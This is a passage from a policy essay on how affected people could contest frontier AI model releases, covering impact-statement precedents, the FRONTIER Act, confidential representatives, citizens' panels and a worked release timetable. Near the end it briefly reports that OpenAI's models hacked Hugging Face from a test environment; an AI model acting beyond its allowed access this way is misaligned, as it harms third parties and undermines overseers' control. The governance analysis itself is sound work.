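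Much of the harm would fall on people who have no agreement with the developer. Someone could use a model to attack a volunteer's software even if the volunteer is not the developer's customer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes AI developers as having public authority in practice without the usual public authorisation. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that when the US government judges drugs, vehicles or building projects, it publishes criteria, takes comments or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually review.

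Release is also hard to undo. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but attackers will still know about any flaws the model has already helped them find. ARI's plan would let officials order a dangerous model out of service, but they could not retrieve downloaded copies of its weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computing power can run. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, releasing the weights can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new public report. This is a sensible trigger because objections raised after the weights are released come too late.

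### Nearly everyone may be affected

A frontier model affects far more people than a ski resort, which affects one valley. OpenAI passed a billion monthly users in June, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, and its models also affect people who don't use them. Agencies already struggle to handle comments from far fewer people. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) contrasts a 1977 impact statement, in which the comments and replies filled fifteen pages, with a 2020 project that drew about 59,000 comments. If one in a thousand OpenAI users commented on a release, reading the comments at five minutes each would take one person about 42 years of full-time work.

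But the developer would need to answer only the distinct points, and submissions in a large campaign often repeat the same few. Most of the submissions on the withdrawal of the NEPA regulations were form letters. Language models can help sort submissions. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) applies them to comments on environmental reviews and leaves the decisions to people, partly because misread comments could lead to lawsuits and damage public trust. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a chatbot that would explain to each commenter how a planned rule affects someone in their position, but notes the risk that structured forms would force people's concerns into preset categories.

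As in Amsterdam, whether an objection is sound does not depend on how many people make it. For example, a single software maintainer could show that the developer's tests missed a common type of program.

### A general-purpose model has no single use

An impact statement describes one project in one place, but a frontier model may answer phones, draft letters and search software for flaws, often as part of a larger product. A model card is a short report on one model's performance, and the standard example covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. Mehta and colleagues argue that the format would be practically useless for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, whose answers depended on several models, safety filters and user feedback. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also lists uncertainty about later effects as one reason release decisions are difficult.

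Agencies have also had to forecast activities they did not control. The Forest Service could not know how much private land people would build on in the Methow Valley, so it published competing estimates. A developer could do the same for the uses it is actively selling, and for abilities that are important regardless of who has them, such as breaking into computers.

That still leaves out a lot, because the developer cannot predict what its model will do in a particular call centre or benefits office. This limits the older rules more than any other obstacle does.

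### Some findings would help attackers

A detailed account of how a model gets past a safeguard could serve as instructions for doing so. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* calls this the strongest argument for keeping the federal framework private, though the argument justifies hiding the tests rather than the rules.

It is often obvious who should be told about the most dangerous findings. If testers discover that a model can exploit a flaw in software maintained by a volunteer, publishing the flaw would help attackers, but telling her privately would let her fix it. Other findings could go to representatives who must keep them secret, as members of a French works council must with confidential documents.

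These representatives would need proper access. Outside evaluators often get limited use of the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Wider access also has risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions theft of intellectual property and manipulation of the model.

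### Models change faster than people can comment

Environmental reviews took years, and the comment period alone usually lasted 45 days. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the administration had cleared it for a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A 45-day comment period would have lasted nearly four times as long as those 12 days.

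Some of the haste is a political choice. The Next Web reports that the White House replaced a plan for a mandatory 90-day review with a voluntary 30-day review. Developers could also keep one document up to date, as Mehta and colleagues propose, with a log of every change. People could comment on it at any time and would only need to read the changes.

A standing document would work well for small updates. But a big jump in ability would immediately make much of it obsolete, and such jumps are what people most need to discuss. A release like that would need its own pause, which would also delay defenders who want to use the model for repairs.

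### The developer is a private company

NEPA binds federal agencies and the Gunning principles bind public bodies, so neither requires a private developer to answer members of the public. But legislatures can impose that duty on private companies. French law requires MetLife and Infopro, both private companies, to give their works councils a reasoned answer.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed verifier. A developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would act on recommended corrections, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether that was enough. The public would get a way to contact the developer, but the developer would have no duty to reply to them.

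CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive supports mandatory outside reviews, so at least one large developer accepts some outside accountability. Companies would probably resist replying to affected groups because it would take more staff time and give opponents a document to quote in court, but it is no harder in principle than replying to an auditor.

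### Proposals for changing the review

Several plans would change who checks a model but give affected people little role. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), a paper on Executive Order 14409, Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

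Liu admits that the assessors would add time and expense but thinks this is manageable, because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The published criteria would let a rural hospital argue that it qualified for early access. The assessors would help the hospital less, because they would also work in secret and would be independent of the developers but not of the department that funds them.

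The FRONTIER Act comes closer to tiered disclosure. As under SB 53, a developer would publish a report by the time it releases a model and explain any redactions, but it would also send the full text to a Commerce Department official. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the verifiers' reports and ask for a review of any redaction that seemed too broad. They might then act rather like confidential representatives for their residents, though the opt-in provisions don't require them to consult anyone. The largest developers would have to pay for assessments at least every six months.

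One clause in the July text would leave the public worse off. It would allow a developer that first released a model confidentially for security reasons to postpone its public report until the wider release. Outsiders would then not see the report while selected partners were using the model.

The bill's sponsors have since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of three serious bills now before Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. One of the three, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about this power. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Anthropic's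 plan would let the government block or reverse a deployment. All of these plans need a well-funded reviewer, but Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers the federal testing centre's $15 million budget too small for systematic work.

Mehta and colleagues pay more attention to what the public can see. They start from Reward Reports, a form on which designers record what they expect a system to do, how it might fail, which outside bodies it deals with and what they change later. Each new edition would draw on users' complaints, sorted by standard measures such as accuracy and bias. The main difficulty is staffing, since they note that few organisations have enough people to handle comments on that scale. Relying on users' complaints can also miss people who have never used the model, such as a volunteer whose software someone else uses it to attack.

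Proposals for citizens' panels mostly concern how AI should behave in general. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes selecting 100 Americans at random for two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three "constitutions", documents that set a model's values. A company could sell a model to the federal government only if it had trained the model on one of the three. The public would presumably pay for the panel's time, and developers would pay to train models on a text they might not have written.

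Landemore wants a worldwide consultation through existing chatbots, followed by online discussions and then citizens' assemblies. The first stage could be quick, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in a week in 2025. But the companies' models would summarise the answers, and Landemore accepts that these models tend to understate moral differences between cultures. The assemblies would capture these differences better but could take years.

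*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* explains why an assembly should not rule on individual technical emergencies, which require speed, expertise and information that may be dangerous to share. The assembly could instead set risk limits beforehand and judge afterwards whether institutions had kept to them. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) similarly allows for less public control over releases than over a model's rules. This division seems sensible, since SB 53 lets developers set their own risk thresholds and an assembly could give reviewers better ones.

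### A worked release

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that answers customer-service calls and is also very good at finding software flaws. The model will run on the developer's servers. The following timetable is an illustration with invented figures.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer publishes a summary, opens a confidential file and privately tells software maintainers about any flaws its tests found |
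| 1 to 21 | Anyone can comment on the summary, and representatives read the file and question the developer's staff |
| 30 | The developer publishes a reply to each substantial point, with the change it will make or its reason for making none |
| 31 to 35 | The representatives state publicly whether the reply deals with what they saw, without revealing secrets |
| 35 | The developer may release the model, unless a regulator finds that it has left a substantial point unanswered |

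The public summary would be about four pages long and contain:

- the uses the developer is selling, and how often the model fails at each in tests (for example, it gives the wrong refund policy in 3 of 100 simulated calls);
- which languages and groups of callers the tests covered;
- the kinds of attack the model makes easier, without instructions;
- energy and water use, since *Expert Assessment* (2025) wants environmental assessments before release;
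- what the developer does not know, and what it has withheld and why;
- the test results that would make it cancel or delay the release.

The confidential file would hold the full test reports, details of how safeguards failed and the developer's forecast of who will buy the model. A regulator would choose six organisations, perhaps including an open-source foundation, a hospital association and a call-centre union. Each would appoint a representative and an expert, who would see only the parts of the file they needed; the union's appointees, for example, would not need a list of software flaws.

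The developer would also have to compare its plan with the alternatives:

| Option | Effect on the software volunteer | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| No release | No attacks with this model, though a rival's may soon be as capable | Hospitals lose a tool for finding flaws; call centres may buy from a rival |
| Staged release, with general access on day 50 | Time to repair her software before attackers get the model | Partners get a 15-day advantage |
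| Restricted access for approved customers only | Fewer attackers, until a comparable model is available | Small organisations may struggle to get approved |
| General release on day 35, as planned | Up to 15 days of exposure | Everyone gets access at once, and the developer can still withdraw it |

The volunteer and her users need 50 days to repair a serious flaw and install the new version. She has known about the flaw since day 0, so a release on day 35 would come 15 days too early and leave some of her users exposed. Her representative could ask for a staged release that ends on day 50, and the developer would have to agree or explain publicly why the 15 days mattered more to it. The union might point out that the tests included no callers with strong accents and ask for another test. If the developer later wanted to publish the weights, it would have to go through the process again.

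Twelve people working for 25 days at $1,000 a day each would cost $300,000. The delay would cost the developer much more, and anyone who could have used the model in those five weeks would have to wait.

The design would fail if a rival released a similar model on day 10, because the developer would be holding back its own model for little benefit and might lose customers. A leak of the confidential file could do real damage, and so could a maintainer who ignored the warning. The six organisations would not represent most of the people affected, particularly those in other countries.

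The developer could also reply to every point without addressing its substance, much as the Canadian department did when it gave the same paragraph six times. The regulator in this example can require a reply but cannot reject a poor one. Giving it that power would turn the process into a form of licensing, which could cause delays and political pressure.

The process also would not cover harm that happens before day 0. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face from a test environment, when there was no planned release for anyone to comment on. ARI's plan covers internal use, but it has developers send their quarterly reports on automated AI research to the government in confidence, and it divides oversight among officials, developers and accredited verifiers.

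### Contesting the use instead of the model

A sceptic could reasonably say that people should contest a system where an organisation puts it to use. The deployer can name the task, the staff and the people affected, and can consult them earlier than a model developer can.

Los Angeles County residents gave their views on a proposed wildfire-risk tool between December 2025 and mid-March 2026. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) reports that the tool then existed only as sketches of screens, scenarios and simulated results. Nobody had trained a predictive model, so the residents' concerns could still affect the design. A frontier developer can't easily give affected people the same chance, because it needs a trained model before it can report what the model does.

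The deployer's setting can also change the result in ways that tests of the algorithm alone would not show. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help decide which child-welfare reports to investigate. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) cites an independent analysis in which the algorithm alone produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in the rate of cases selected. Workers reduced the disparity to 9 per cent by considering each case more broadly and allowing for the algorithm's limits.

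A deployer can consult at length without considering objections to its system's premise. The same county's four-year process included competitive procurement, an ethical review and two evaluations, but according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, it filtered out such objections before participation began. According to the ethical review, it was "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate predictive tool, though Amsterdam's Participation Council made several such arguments against Smart Check.

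Some harms come from people who would never consult anyone or publish an impact assessment, such as criminals who use a new model to attack a hospital. Others come from small effects that add up across thousands of employers, none of whom sees the total. To contest these harms, people have to contest the model's release.

For most other effects the deployer is the better place, including for the call-centre worker, the benefits applicant and the patient. The developer's disclosure would then have a narrower job. Before consulting anyone, a deployer would need from it:

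1. the exact version of the model, with notice before it changes and the option of staying on the old version for a while;
2. test results for the kind of use it plans, broken down by language and group where possible;
3. known failures and the developer's restrictions on use;
4. permission to run its own tests, and to let an outside expert do so;
5. permission to show the results to a works council or similar body under a duty of discretion;
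6. prompt warning of serious problems that other customers have found.

Notice of changes may matter most. If a works council gives its opinion on a model that gets 3 in 100 answers wrong, and the developer replaces that model a month later, the opinion concerns a system that is no longer in use. The judge in the France Télévisions case had no accuracy figure for the new version of Raiponse. A supplier with a duty to log changes and retest could have provided one.

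A large bank may be able to get these terms by negotiating, but a small council or rural hospital probably cannot, so lawmakers would have to make them legal duties for developers. SB 53 requires a developer to publish intended uses and general restrictions, which covers part of the third item and little else on the list.
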